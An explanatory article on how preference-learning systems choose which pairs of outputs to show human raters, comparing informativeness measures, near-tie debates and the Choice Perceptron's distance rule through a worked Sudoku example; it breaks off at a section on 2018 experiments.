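# Choosing which pairs of outputs to show a human rater: informativeness, redundancy, non-domination filters and upper-confidence-bound rules

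## Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they want. In its most common form, a system shows a person, called the rater, two outputs and records which one the rater prefers. The outputs may be chatbot replies, routes for a delivery van, movements of a robot arm or explanations of a step in a puzzle. Each pair is called a query, and the rater's answer is called a label. From a series of labels, the system estimates how the rater would judge unseen outputs. The system must also choose which two outputs to show in each query, and that choice limits how much it can learn from the answer.

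Comparisons are popular because people find the alternatives too difficult. A dispatcher can seldom say how many minutes of driving a litre of fuel is worth, but can usually say which of two routes looks better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) likewise say in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that judging two candidate answers is much easier than writing an ideal one.

### The query loop and the cost of a label

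The system produces or picks two outputs, shows them to the rater, uses the rater's label to update its estimate of their preferences, and repeats with a new pair. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, applied this procedure to Sudokus and logic-grid puzzles, where the outputs are explanations of a single deduction. They also introduced MACHOP, a rule for choosing pairs, which led to better explanations than its predecessor, the Choice Perceptron. Their raters could answer that they had no preference, but such an answer doesn't change the estimate, so the rater's effort in that round is wasted. The team lists making use of these answers as future work.

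Labels are harder to obtain than pairs to label. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) notes that prompting a language model easily yields two candidate responses, while human judgements cost money and take time. In the puzzle study, each of the 30 participants labelled around 400 pairs in 45 to 90 minutes, or one pair every 7 to 14 seconds. The study used most of those labels to check the result, and at most 50 labels per participant to train each of the two methods it compared.

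In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) call showing raters random pairs inefficient when the labelling budget is tight. According to the lecture slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, choosing comparisons well could save 80% of the annotation cost, but the slides give no source for this number. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) suggest that so many studies may test their methods on simulated raters because answers from people are hard to collect.

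### Selecting from a pool, or building outputs in order to ask

A system can select two outputs from a fixed pool, or it can build new ones for the comparison. Much of the older work on preferences assumed a pool, such as a catalogue of products. *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (2016) extended the task to building entirely new items. The reason is that the number of possible configurations of a computer or a travel plan grows exponentially with the number of components, so nobody can list them all, as Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017) point out in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*. Their Choice Perceptron therefore uses a solver, a program that searches for the best combination the constraints allow.

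The rater has to wait while the solver generates a query. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, measured this wait on a route-planning problem. The Choice Perceptron took 0.24 seconds to produce a query with 10 stops and 52 seconds with 20; with 100 stops it exceeded the 300-second limit. Selecting from a pool of 10,000 routes, prepared in under 20 minutes even for the largest problem, took at most 0.05 seconds. The speed comes from the pool rather than their selection rule, since they note that the Choice Perceptron could search the same pool. A pool also permits selection criteria too complicated for a solver to optimise. However, the rater can only see what the pool contains, and Foschini and colleagues, who build their explanations with a solver, consider the dependence on a large precomputed set a disadvantage of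 the pool approach.

Language models fall somewhere between. No catalogue of responses exists, but sampling a few takes little compute, so a system can generate a small pool for each prompt and select from it. One training procedure tested in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) draws sixteen responses to a prompt and asks for a preference between two of them. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations collect their labels once, on responses from fixed models, and cannot adapt the questions to earlier answers.

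### A linear score and three outputs

To generalise from one choice to another, a system needs a description of the outputs. It measures each of them on several objectives, features with a known better direction, such as the number of facts an explanation uses (fewer is better). Write φ_i(y) for the value of objective i on output y. The standard model then scores an output by a weighted sum:

f(y) = w_1 φ_1(y) + w_2 φ_2(y) + … + w_p φ_p(y)

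The system has to learn the preference weights w_1 to w_p, which measure how much each objective matters to the rater. Foschini and colleagues minimise every objective, so a lower score is better and every weight should be positive. Dragone and colleagues and Defresne and colleagues maximise a utility instead, which reverses the signs in their formulas. Solvers often require the linear form, but a weighted sum cannot represent a rater who tolerates three constraints and gives up at the fourth.

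For example, two explanations from the puzzle study justify writing a 6 in the same cell of a Sudoku. Explanation A is that the row needs a 6, the other two blocks it crosses already contain one, and the row's other two cells in this block are filled. It uses 4 facts (digits already on the grid) and 3 constraints (rules about one row and two blocks). Explanation B is that the other eight cells of the block are full and 6 is the missing digit, which uses 8 facts and 1 constraint. Foschini and colleagues consider B easier to understand, although it contains more pieces. A third explanation, C, invented for this example, uses 5 facts and 3 constraints. Written as (facts, constraints), the three are A = (4,3), B = (8,1) and C = (5,3). The real experiments used twelve finer counts for Sudoku, but this example uses two to keep the arithmetic simple.

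Suppose the system starts with equal weights, w = (1,1). The scores are then 7 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C, and A looks best.

### What a label says about the weights

People answer inconsistently, so the link between scores and labels has to be a matter of probability. Nearly all the work in this field uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. With lower scores better, the probability that the rater chooses y over y′ is

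P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(f(y) − f(y′)))

Two outputs with equal scores each have a one-half probability of being chosen, and the higher-scoring output's probability approaches one as the gap widens. With w = (1,1), A leads B by 2 points, so the predicted probability that the rater chooses A is 88%. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, as Liu and colleagues note, because only the gap matters. Combined with the linear score, the formula becomes ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs' objectives. A label on A and B therefore provides information about the weights only through the difference between the two outputs, which here is four facts against two constraints.

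Researchers who lack human raters often use this same formula to simulate them, drawing labels from it with hidden weights. Defresne and colleagues did this, with an allowance for indifference, and then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the answers. This matters when judging the evidence, because a learner whose assumptions match the simulator exactly has an advantage that it may not have with people.

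Now let the rater pick B over A. The Choice Perceptron and MACHOP both revise the weights with a simple rule, the perceptron update:

new w = w + η (φ(rejected) − φ(chosen))

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The rule adds weight to objectives on which the rejected output was worse and takes weight from those on which the chosen output was worse. In the example the difference is (4,3) − (8,1) = (−4,2), so facts become cheaper and constraints dearer. The result depends heavily on η:

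| Output | Facts, constraints | Score at the start, w = (1,1) | After η = 0.2, w = (0.2,1.4) | After η = 1, w = (−3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 3 | 7 | 5.0 | −3 |
| B | 8, 1 | 9 | 3.0 | −21 |
| C | 5, 3 | 8 | 5.2 | −6 |

With η = 0.2, the update makes B the best output and keeps both weights positive, as intended. With η = 1, the weight on facts turns negative, so the system treats every additional fact as an improvement and ranks C above A only because C contains a superfluous fact. The update rule does not prevent this. In this example, only learning rates between 0.1 and 0.25 reverse the ranking of A and B while keeping both weights positive. This range would change if the objectives were measured in other units, which is why the puzzle experiments also had to deal with scale.

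The size of the perceptron update also doesn't depend on how surprising the label is. Had the rater picked A, as the starting weights predicted, the step would have been just as long in the opposite direction. Maximum likelihood instead fits the weights to make the labels collected so far as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Defresne and colleagues show that one gradient step of this method is a perceptron step multiplied by the probability that the current weights gave to the opposite answer, so more surprising labels move the weights further. Bayesian updating, which Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, keeps a probability distribution over possible weights. It multiplies the probability of each candidate set of weights by the probability that those weights gave to the observed label.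 The distribution shows where the system is still uncertain, but the computation required rises steeply in large problems.

### Regret

Success is usually measured by regret, which is how much worse the system's choice is than the best available output under the rater's true weights. Suppose the true weights are (1,3), so that a constraint bothers the rater as much as three facts. The true scores are then 13 for A, 11 for B and 14 for C. A system still using the weights (1,1) recommends A and incurs a regret of 13 − 11 = 2. Foschini and colleagues divide by the score of the best output, which gives a relative regret of 2/11, or 18%. After the label and the update with η = 0.2, the system recommends B and the regret is zero, although its weights are still far from the true ones because they count a constraint as heavily as seven facts.

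Dragone and colleagues apply the measure differently. They compare the best available output with the best one in the query, and average the difference over all rounds, because a rater who sees only bad options may lose interest. They proved an upper bound on this average for any rater who is at least as likely to choose a better output as a worse one. One part of the bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. The other is proportional to the share of rounds in which the query is uninformative, meaning that the label, on average, brings no gain in utility by the rater's own standards. More rounds don't reduce this second part unless that share falls.

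Regret also depends on how a system learns from its labels, so a difference in regret between two complete systems does not prove that one chose better queries. Defresne and colleagues kept the Choice Perceptron's method of choosing queries and replaced only its update with repeated maximum-likelihood fitting. Relative regret fell from 2.7% to 1.4% on 10-stop routes, but rose from 6.6% to 8.6% on a task of configuring computers.

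### What the labels are for

Which questions are better depends on the purpose. If the system only has to find the best output among A, B and C, one reliable label on A and B is enough. A preference for B over A means that the rater penalizes a constraint more than two facts, and B is the best output for any such penalty. If the aim is to learn this person's weights, because tomorrow's Sudoku will offer different explanations, the same label leaves the weights largely undetermined. The penalty for a constraint might equal that for three facts or thirty, and narrowing the range requires comparisons that trade constraints against facts at other rates.

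Ellis and colleagues argue from this gap that pinning down every weight can waste questions, because many different weights lead to the same behaviour. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) provides some evidence from simulated robot tasks, where queries chosen for the regret at stake led to faster convergence than queries chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights, and were easier to answer. The study did not test them on people. The method also requires computing the best behaviour for any candidate weights, which Ellis and colleagues regard as a practical obstacle. Even where weights must carry over to new situations, some deserve more effort than others, since a weight that affects only a few of the outputs the system will rank can stay vague with little effect on the rankings.

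A company training a chatbot uses labels, usually from many raters, to train a reward model, a learned function that scores responses so as to predict the labels. It then trains the language model to produce responses that score well. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A label is useful here only insofar as it improves the finished model on prompts that no rater has seen, so one rater's weights and the better of two responses matter little in themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a reward model fitted to predict comparisons is not necessarily the best one to train against. The most useful questions also change during training, because scoring responses precisely is wasted effort once the model no longer produces them.

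Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match conventional training on 200,000. The method updates the reward model and the language model as labels arrive, and uses uncertainty about the reward to help choose which responses to compare. A larger model simulated the raters, and the reduction in labels comes from several changes to the training procedure, including the choice of pairs.

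## What makes a comparison informative

A label is informative only if different preference weights would have led to different labels. Suppose that the two weights for the three Sudoku explanations are positive and add up to 1, so that only w_1, the weight on facts, is unknown, and that the rater never errs. A beats B if 4w_1 is larger than 2w_2, or equivalently if w_1 is above 1/3, so a label on this pair rules out all weights on one side of 1/3. C uses one more fact than A and the same constraints, so A beats C under any positive weight on facts, and a label on that pair rules out nothing.

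Information theory expresses this difference in bits. One bit is the value of learning the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If all values of w_1 between 0 and 1 are equally likely at the start, the rater will pick A over B with a probability of 2/3, and the label is worth

−(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) = 0.918 bits

The label on A and C provides 0 bits of information. These figures hold only for a rater who never makes mistakes. When raters do make mistakes, a label can be unpredictable without being informative, and the common measures of informativeness no longer rank the same pair highest.

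### Volume removal

A Bayesian update multiplies the probability of each candidate weight by the likelihood of the rater's label, which brings the total below 1, and the system then rescales it. Volume removal scores a query by how much the total falls before rescaling. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) uses a cautious version, which assumes the rater will give whichever label removes less volume and picks the pair that removes the most under that assumption. If the rater never errs, comparing A with B removes at least a third of the possible weights, while comparing A with C removes none.

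Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that showing the rater the same output twice maximizes this measure, even though the answer provides no information. The rater picks each copy with a probability of one half, whatever the rater's weights, so either label halves the probability of every candidate and removes half the volume. Rescaling then restores the original distribution. No pair can have an expected volume removal above one half. In the example, A against B reaches only 1 − (2/3)² − (1/3)² = 0.44, even with a perfect rater.

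Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the objective's many local optima, where solvers tend to stop and where the questions may be more informative than at the global optimum. If they are right, a better solver could produce less informative questions.

Volume removal can also favour outputs that differ too little for a person to notice. In one example, a household robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely at first. Under volume removal, the robot asks the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. This divides the range in half, but the user can't see the difference.

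### Information gain

Information gain is the expected reduction in the system's uncertainty about the weights. For a query with outputs y and y′, it equals

information gain = H(label) − average over w of H(label given w)

where H is entropy, the quantity calculated in bits above. H(label) measures how unpredictable the label is for the system. The average that follows measures how unpredictable it would still be for someone who knew the rater's weights exactly.

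Because of this subtraction, information gain counts only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of labels and can be reduced by collecting more. The subtraction removes aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the rater's own answers, which remains however much the system learns.

The table below gives these quantities for a rater whose errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with w_1 again equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It includes another invented explanation, D = (6,2), halfway between A and B. Small mismatches in the last digit come from rounding.

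| Query | Expected volume removed | Entropy of the label (bits) | Part due to the rater's randomness (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.456 | 0.935 | 0.641 | 0.295 |
| A and D | 0.478 | 0.968 | 0.858 | 0.111 |
| A and C | 0.471 | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.014 |
| A and A | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The pair A and B is clearly the best query by information gain. Volume removal and the plain entropy of the label both rank it last and the identical pair first. Information gain also depends on the size of the differences between outputs. A perfect rater's label on A and D would also split the weights at 1/3 and give 0.918 bits. But D differs from A by only two facts and one constraint, so the score gap is half as large, the rater errs more often, and the information gain falls to 0.111 bits.

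Bıyık and colleagues show that information gain takes no more computation than volume removal, up to a constant factor, and is lowest for a pair of identical outputs. They also show that choosing queries from a finite set one at a time, without planning ahead, collects at least 95% of the information in the best possible sequence after about three times as many queries. Information gain also provides a stopping rule. If each query has a penalty in the same units, the system should stop as soon as no query's expected gain exceeds its penalty.

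The two measures were tested on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving a car, tossing objects into baskets and reaching among obstacles with a robot arm. For each of 100 sets of hidden weights, simulated raters answered queries from a pool of 500,000. In all four tasks, the estimated weights approached the true ones faster with information gain. The simulated raters followed exactly the choice formula the learner assumed.

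The main weakness of information gain is that it depends on a model of the rater. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as accurate as their model of how people choose. If the model assumes too little randomness in people's choices, for instance, the system will overrate pairs that people find hard to tell apart. Information gain also requires the computation needed to maintain a full Bayesian distribution, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that maintaining one can mean assuming a simple reward model.

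### Ensemble disagreement

A common substitute for the full distribution is an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same labels. The models should make similar predictions on pairs where the labels are enough to determine which output is better, but may differ on other pairs. The system then selects the pairs on which the predictions vary most.

Suppose an ensemble has three members, which give facts weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. They predict that the rater will choose A over B with probabilities of 20%, 45% and 94%, and A over C with probabilities of 52%, 57% and 69%. The predictions are spread much more widely for A and B, as they should be. Kaufmann and colleagues name the variance of the ensemble's outputs as a popular measure of this spread. They also list the average divergence of each member from the ensemble's mean. When calculated from the predicted label probabilities,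 this average divergence is the ensemble's estimate of the information gain.

The quality of these estimates depends on the variety within the ensemble. If all three members put the weight on facts near 0.8 and the rater's true weight is 0.1, their predictions about A and B will agree, and the system will assign little value to the comparison that would correct them. A full Bayesian distribution is less prone to this error because it keeps some probability on every set of weights that its starting assumptions allow.

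Some systems combine disagreement with other criteria. DUO, for example, selects robot trajectories for informativeness, diversity and closeness to the robot's current behaviour (*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

### Fisher information

Fisher information measures how precisely a label can pin down the weights in the neighbourhood of a particular estimate. Under the Bradley-Terry model with a linear score, one query contributes the matrix

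p(1 − p) d dᵀ, with d = φ(y) − φ(y′)

Here p is the probability that the rater chooses y, and d is the list of differences between the two outputs. The outer product d dᵀ is the matrix of all products of two entries of d. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal, equals the sum of the squared differences and gives a rough measure of the matrix's size.

Suppose a rater gives each fact a weight of 1 and each constraint a weight of 2. Outputs A and B both score 10, so p is 0.5 and p(1 − p) is 0.25. They differ by −4 facts and 2 constraints, and the squares of these differences add up to 20, so the trace is 0.25 × 20 = 5. Output C scores 11 and differs from A by only one fact. The rater picks C over A 73% of the time, so p(1 − p) is 0.197 and the trace is about 0.2. By this measure, a label on A and B carries about 25 times as much information as a label on A and C.

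The calculation requires the weights the system is still learning, so in practice the system uses its current estimate. A poor estimate can be very misleading. If the rater's true weights are (2,1), then A leads B by 6 points, the rater almost always picks A, and the trace for this query drops from 5 to 0.05. Information gain averages over all plausible weights, so it depends less on a single guess.

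The trace also doesn't depend on direction. Repeating the query on A and B never distinguishes the weights (1,2) from (2,4), because both make the two outputs equal. A query on A and C does, because the rater would choose A 73% of the time under (1,2) and 88% under (2,4). Methods from experimental design therefore evaluate the sum of all the queries' matrices. D-optimal design minimizes the volume of the region of plausible weights, while G-optimal design reduces the uncertainty of the least certain prediction.

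The formula also explains why some randomness in the answers can help. A perfectly consistent rater who prefers B to A gives the same label every time, so the system learns only that a constraint counts for more than two facts. If a rater errs according to the Bradley-Terry formula and picks B in 88% of repeated trials, the system can infer that B leads by 2 points. Kaufmann and colleagues also observe that in reward learning generally, a rater's errors can show how strongly they prefer one output, which faultless answers cannot.

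### Two kinds of near-tie

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the rater considers the two outputs equally good, but a tie is informative only if the outputs differ. Two outputs can tie because they are the same or because several large differences between them cancel out. For a rater with weights (1,2), A against A and A against B are both exact ties, but comparing A with itself gives no information, while comparing A with B gives the most informative label in the table.

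A short approximation makes the distinction precise. As long as the system is fairly sure of the score gap between the outputs,

information gain ≈ 0.72 × p(1 − p) × variance of the score gap

in bits, where the variance describes the system's uncertainty about the gap. For an identical pair, the gap is certainly zero, so its variance is zero too. For A and B, the gap is 6w_1 − 2, which is very uncertain when w_1 could be anything from 0 to 1. A tie can raise p(1 − p) to at most 0.25, whereas the variance has no such ceiling. Most of the difference between a good query and a poor one therefore tends to come from the variance.

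Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, built a selection rule on this combination to avoid wasting queries on pairs whose answer is already obvious from earlier labels or ambiguous because of noise. Their model represents each output and the rater's ideal output as points in space, and the rater tends to choose whichever output is closer to the ideal. Each pair has its own noise constant, which determines how reliably the rater answers for a given gap in distance.

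Their rule, called equiprobable, max-variance, gives each pair the score

noise constant × standard deviation of the gap − λ × |p − 1/2|

where p is now the system's average prediction and λ sets the penalty for a predictable answer. A larger noise constant means a more reliable answer. Applied to the Sudoku example with a noise constant of 1, the standard deviation is 1.73 for A and B, 0.87 for A and D, 0.29 for A and C, and 0 for A and A. The identical pair avoids the penalty entirely, but A and B still wins unless λ is above 11.

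Canal and colleagues also devised a rule that needs less computation. It requires the current best estimate of the rater's ideal point to be equally far from both outputs, instead of requiring equal probabilities. They tested both rules with simulated raters, who compared pairs of foods from a map of 10,000 items built from about 960,000 human judgements of similarity. After up to 80 queries, the two rules located the ideal point about as well as full information gain did, and better than random pairs or two older selection methods.

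The older methods, which ignore noise in the raters' answers, also did worse than random pairs. Canal and colleagues attribute this partly to their random baseline's use of Bayesian estimation to learn from the answers, which the older methods lacked. When the simulated raters erred in a different way from the one the system assumed, all the methods became less accurate, but the new rules kept their lead.

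### The dispute over near-ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for concentrating labels on near-ties. They consider a fixed set of prompts with two responses each, where the goal is to predict the rater's preference correctly in every pair. The system keeps a confidence interval for each pair's score gap. If the whole interval lies above zero, the winner is already clear, even if the interval is wide. A narrow interval that contains zero still leaves the winner uncertain. D-optimal and G-optimal design consider only the widths of the intervals, so they can request labels for pairs whose winner is already clear.

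Their simpler algorithm calculates the remaining uncertainty of each pair,

half the width of the interval − size of the estimated gap

and asks about the pair for which this number is largest. Zhao and Jun prove that the advantage over G-optimal selection can be large. In their example, each of d pairs depends on a different weight. The score gap is 1 in all but one of the pairs and a small number ε in the last. G-optimal selection needs a number of labels in proportion to d/ε², because it treats all the pairs alike. The new rule needs a number in proportion to d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 against 200, leaving aside constants and logarithms.

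A more elaborate algorithm has a bound on the number of labels it needs for any set of pairs. The main term depends on each pair's uncertainty relative to its true score gap, so sets with clear winners need fewer labels than sets with close contests. Zhao and Jun also derive a lower limit on the labels that any reliable method needs. Apart from logarithms, their main term exceeds this limit by a factor that depends on the largest score gap in the set. This factor is at most about 1.2 if no gap exceeds 2, and about 19 if gaps can reach 5. The guarantee requires the algorithm to repeat all the queries from its main phase, because the formula for the confidence intervals isn't valid for queries that the system chose in response to earlier labels. Zhao and Jun also report that their methods needed fewer labels than existing ones on real preference datasets and synthetic data.

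Several systems calculate the entropy of the label separately for each member of an ensemble and select the pair with the highest average. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that this average measures the randomness of the rater's answers rather than how much the system has left to learn. This rule too selects near-ties, the pairs that the ensemble scores as most alike in quality, which are the hardest for a person to judge.

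The table supports this objection. Average entropy corresponds to the column for the rater's randomness, which information gain subtracts, and it ranks the four queries in the opposite order to information gain. The experimental evidence is less clear. Kaufmann and colleagues report that variance and average entropy both often did better than random selection, but that random selection was surprisingly competitive in some studies. They regard the choice between measures as an open question.

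The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Zhao and Jun's rule selects for uncertainty in the estimate rather than entropy. Among pairs with the same estimated gap, it ranks those with wider confidence intervals higher, and the intervals narrow as labels accumulate. An identical pair has an interval of zero width, so the rule gives it no priority, whereas a rule based on average entropy could still select it.

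Researchers still disagree about whether pairs that the rater finds almost equal are worth labelling. The number of labels needed to settle a pair with gap ε grows with 1/ε², so halving the gap requires four times as many labels, and no number of labels would settle an exact tie. Zhao and Jun exclude exact ties by assumption. Their goal gives every pair the same importance, although getting a very close pair wrong hardly changes regret. They argue that a reward model should rank all the responses properly, since a model that identifies only the best of three may still confuse the other two. This argument is strongest for a reward model that must score many kinds of response during training. For a system that only has to recommend one good output, settling close pairs for their own sake is a poor use of labels, even if a few of them help to estimate the weights.

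### Questions that raters find hard

So far, a hard question has meant one that yields little information, but hard questions can also tire or annoy the rater. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research finding that fatigue, boredom and question order influence people's answers, and that people often form their preferences while answering. The Bradley-Terry formula includes none of these effects.

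Bıyık and colleagues asked people how hard they found the queries. Fifteen participants compared simulated car journeys and throws, and twelve compared the movements of a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 queries from volume removal and 15 from information gain in random order, without knowing which was which. They rated the information-gain queries as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer information-gain pairs they could not tell apart, and they preferred the final behaviour learned from information gain.

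These results show that people find questions chosen by information gain easier to answer than those chosen by volume removal, but the study with participants did not include random queries. Simulated raters made only slightly fewer mistakes with information gain than with random pairs, so much of the improvement may come from avoiding the peculiar questions that volume removal selects. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantages on the same tasks, but appears to describe the same experiments, so it is not independent confirmation.

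Letting the rater answer "about equal" also consistently reduced the number of wrong answers in the simulations. In Bıyık and colleagues' version of the choice formula, a rater who sees two identical outputs gives this answer 46% of the time. The system can use the answer to update the weights because it is evidence that the scores are close. MACHOP discards it. With this option, an identical pair was also no longer a global optimum for volume removal, which had been that method's worst defect.

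In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people answer unreliably both when two outputs are nearly identical and when they are so different that there is no basis for comparison. They therefore doubt the usual formula, which implies that a larger score gap always makes answers more reliable. Their claim is plausible, but they cite no study of raters to support it.

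Their model uses an ideal point for the rater, as Canal and colleagues' does. It assumes that people judge an output less precisely the further it lies from their ideal. If s and s′ are the squared distances of the two outputs from the ideal point, the probability of choosing the first is

P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), with g = (s′ − s) / (σ √(s² + s′²))

where σ sets the amount of noise. If the outputs are nearly the same, s and s′ are almost equal and the probability is close to one half. The same happens if the outputs lie far from the ideal on opposite sides, because the noise grows faster than the gap. However, the model does not make all dissimilar pairs unreliable. If one output is exactly at the ideal and the other is very far away, the rater's answer is as reliable as the model allows. The formula therefore captures the difficulty of choosing between two bad outputs better than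 a lack of common ground between very different ones.

Info-Synth, the selection method that Nadagouda and colleagues propose, constructs the query instead of searching a pool for one. It places the two outputs on opposite sides of the current estimate of the rater's ideal point, along the direction in which that estimate is most uncertain, and then searches for the best distance between them. In one dimension, an intermediate distance is best. If the estimate is off by s, the rater's answer is most reliable when the outputs lie a distance s on either side of the estimate, because one of them then coincides with the rater's ideal. The outputs should therefore move closer together as the estimate improves.

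*Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (2024) notes the common objection that people may be unable to interpret the artificial outputs in constructed queries. For text, a point chosen in the model's space may not correspond to any actual sentence. Nadagouda and colleagues therefore also look for the real pair that best approximates the constructed one. Replacing each point with its nearest real output can ruin the query's geometry, so they filter whole pairs by how well they match the ideal conditions and calculate the information gain only for those that pass.

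On synthetic data in four dimensions, Info-Synth estimated the ideal point more accurately than random queries. It also beat an earlier method of constructing queries when noise was high, and about matched it when noise was low. Nadagouda and colleagues concede that this comparison is imperfect because the earlier method was not designed for their model of the rater. They also tested the approximation on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, using one randomly chosen rater. It predicted that person's choices about as well as a search through all the available pairs, and took much less time to select each query. When used to tune the controller of a simulated wheeled robot, Info-Synth produced the smallest tracking errors, although the pool search sometimes came close. The main experiments compare ways of selecting queries, so they don't establish whether the new model describes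 people better than the ordinary one.

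## Two outputs that are too alike: the distance term of the Choice Perceptron

Measures such as information gain are hard to use when a solver builds the outputs, because nonlinear quantities are hard for solvers to optimise, as Defresne and colleagues note for variance. The Choice Perceptron therefore uses the distance between the two outputs, a simpler quantity that a solver can handle.

### Building outputs that nobody can list

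Constructive preference elicitation is the task of learning what a person wants when the system has to assemble the outputs from parts. *Constructive Preference Elicitation* (Dragone, Teso and Passerini, 2018) gives the example of a tourist planning a trip to Italy. She must decide which cities to visit and in what order, how to travel between them, how long to stay in each and what to do there. Her budget and the length of her holiday rule out some plans, and her preferences rank the rest. A solver constructs the plans for each query and, after the last label, the plan the system recommends.

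Older methods suit this task poorly. Bayesian methods are too slow, and methods based on worst-case regret assume that the rater never contradicts herself. Recommending what similar customers chose also fails, because two people rarely choose exactly the same configuration. Dragone and colleagues also warn about active learning methods, which select examples to label. These methods often select the examples a model is least certain about, which can be too similar or too uninteresting for a person to judge.

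SetMargin, the first method designed for constructive tasks, avoids similar outputs without measuring distance. *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* explains that the solver makes a pair by looking for two sets of weights and two outputs at once. Both sets of weights must fit the earlier labels as well as possible, and each output must beat the other under one of the sets, by a margin that the solver tries to make large. In the Sudoku example, SetMargin could pair A with B, because A wins if facts matter most and B wins if constraints do. It could not find a positive margin for A and C, since no positive weights put C ahead. SetMargin's drawback is that its optimisation problem is complicated and accepts only yes-or-no features and numbers that depend linearly on them, such as a price.

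### How the rule chooses the second output

The Choice Perceptron builds the pair in two steps. With lower scores better, as in the version that Foschini and colleagues use, the steps are

first output y¹ = the output with the lowest f(y)

second output y² = the output with the lowest (1 − γ) f(y) − γ d(y, y¹)

Here d is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two outputs over all objectives. A and B differ by 4 facts and 2 constraints, so their distance is 6, while A and C are 1 apart. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much distance counts relative to the score. The only other requirement is that the two outputs differ on at least one objective.

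Dragone and colleagues set γ to 1/t in round t, and Foschini and colleagues describe the same schedule. In round 1 only distance counts. From round 2 onwards, dividing the expression by 1 − γ shows that the solver minimises

f(y) − d(y, y¹) / (t − 1)

One unit of distance can therefore make up for 1 point of score in round 2, 1/9 of a point in round 10 and 1/99 of a point in round 100.

The two parts of the rule roughly match the two factors in the earlier approximation of information gain. A good score keeps the second output close to the first in estimated quality, so the label is hard to predict. Distance between the outputs leaves more room for uncertainty about the gap in their quality. As γ falls, the rule loses this second advantage, which usually matters more.

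The method also works with queries of three or more outputs. The solver then adds up the distances from the first output to each of the others, but not the distances among the others. So two later outputs can both be far from the first and still be near-copies of each other.

### What the regret theorem covers

Dragone and colleagues derived their rule from the regret bound mentioned earlier. In full, it limits the expected average regret after T rounds to

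‖w\*‖ √(2β/η + 4R²) / (α √T) + 2R ‖w\*‖ M / T

where ‖w\*‖ is the length of the rater's true weight vector, η is the learning rate, R is an upper limit on the length of any output's list of objectives, and M is the number of rounds with an uninformative query. The theorem assumes a linear score, true weights that stay fixed, a constant learning rate and a rater who is at least as likely to choose a better output as a worse one. The Bradley-Terry model satisfies the last condition, but so do many others.

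The remaining constants, α and β, describe the queries. The gain of a query is the average amount by which the chosen output beats the rejected one under the rater's true weights. In every informative round, the gain must be at least α times the regret of the worse output shown. β is an upper limit on the average gain as measured by the system's current weights. A low β means that the rater's answers often contradict those weights.

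In the proof, the length of the learned weight vector grows at most in proportion to √T, and each informative round moves the vector towards the true weights by at least ηα times that round's regret. Total regret in these rounds can therefore grow no faster than √T, which gives the first term of the bound.

The theorem covers any rule for choosing queries, including random choice, because every rule has some values of α, β and M. It therefore isn't evidence that distance is a good criterion. The argument for distance is heuristic. Dragone and colleagues want a large α, but the gain depends on weights they can't observe, so they make the two outputs as different as possible and expect the gain to grow with the difference. To keep β small, they look for outputs with similar estimated scores.

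The theorem also uses "informative" in an unusual sense. If the rater considers two outputs equally good, the pair has zero gain and counts as uninformative. For a rater with weights (1,2), this includes the pair A and B, which is the best query by Fisher information. The pair A and C counts as informative because the rater usually picks A.

Near-copies weaken the bound by lowering α instead. For a Bradley-Terry rater with weights (1,3), comparing A with B allows an α of 0.76, while comparing A with C allows only 0.15. Since α must hold in all informative rounds, a single comparison of A with C makes the first term about five times as large. The bound is loose for both values of α. No pair of these three explanations can have a regret above 2. With β at zero and no uninformative rounds, the bound falls below 2 only after about 1,100 rounds with the higher α and 27,000 with the lower.

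### The experiments of 2018

Dragone and colleagues tested the Choice Perceptron on three tasks, with twenty simulated raters per experiment. The raters' answers followed the Bradley-Terry formula, extended to sets of more than two outputs. From the third round on, the system tuned its learning rate using the answers it had collected, so the experiments did not use the constant rate that the theorem assumes.

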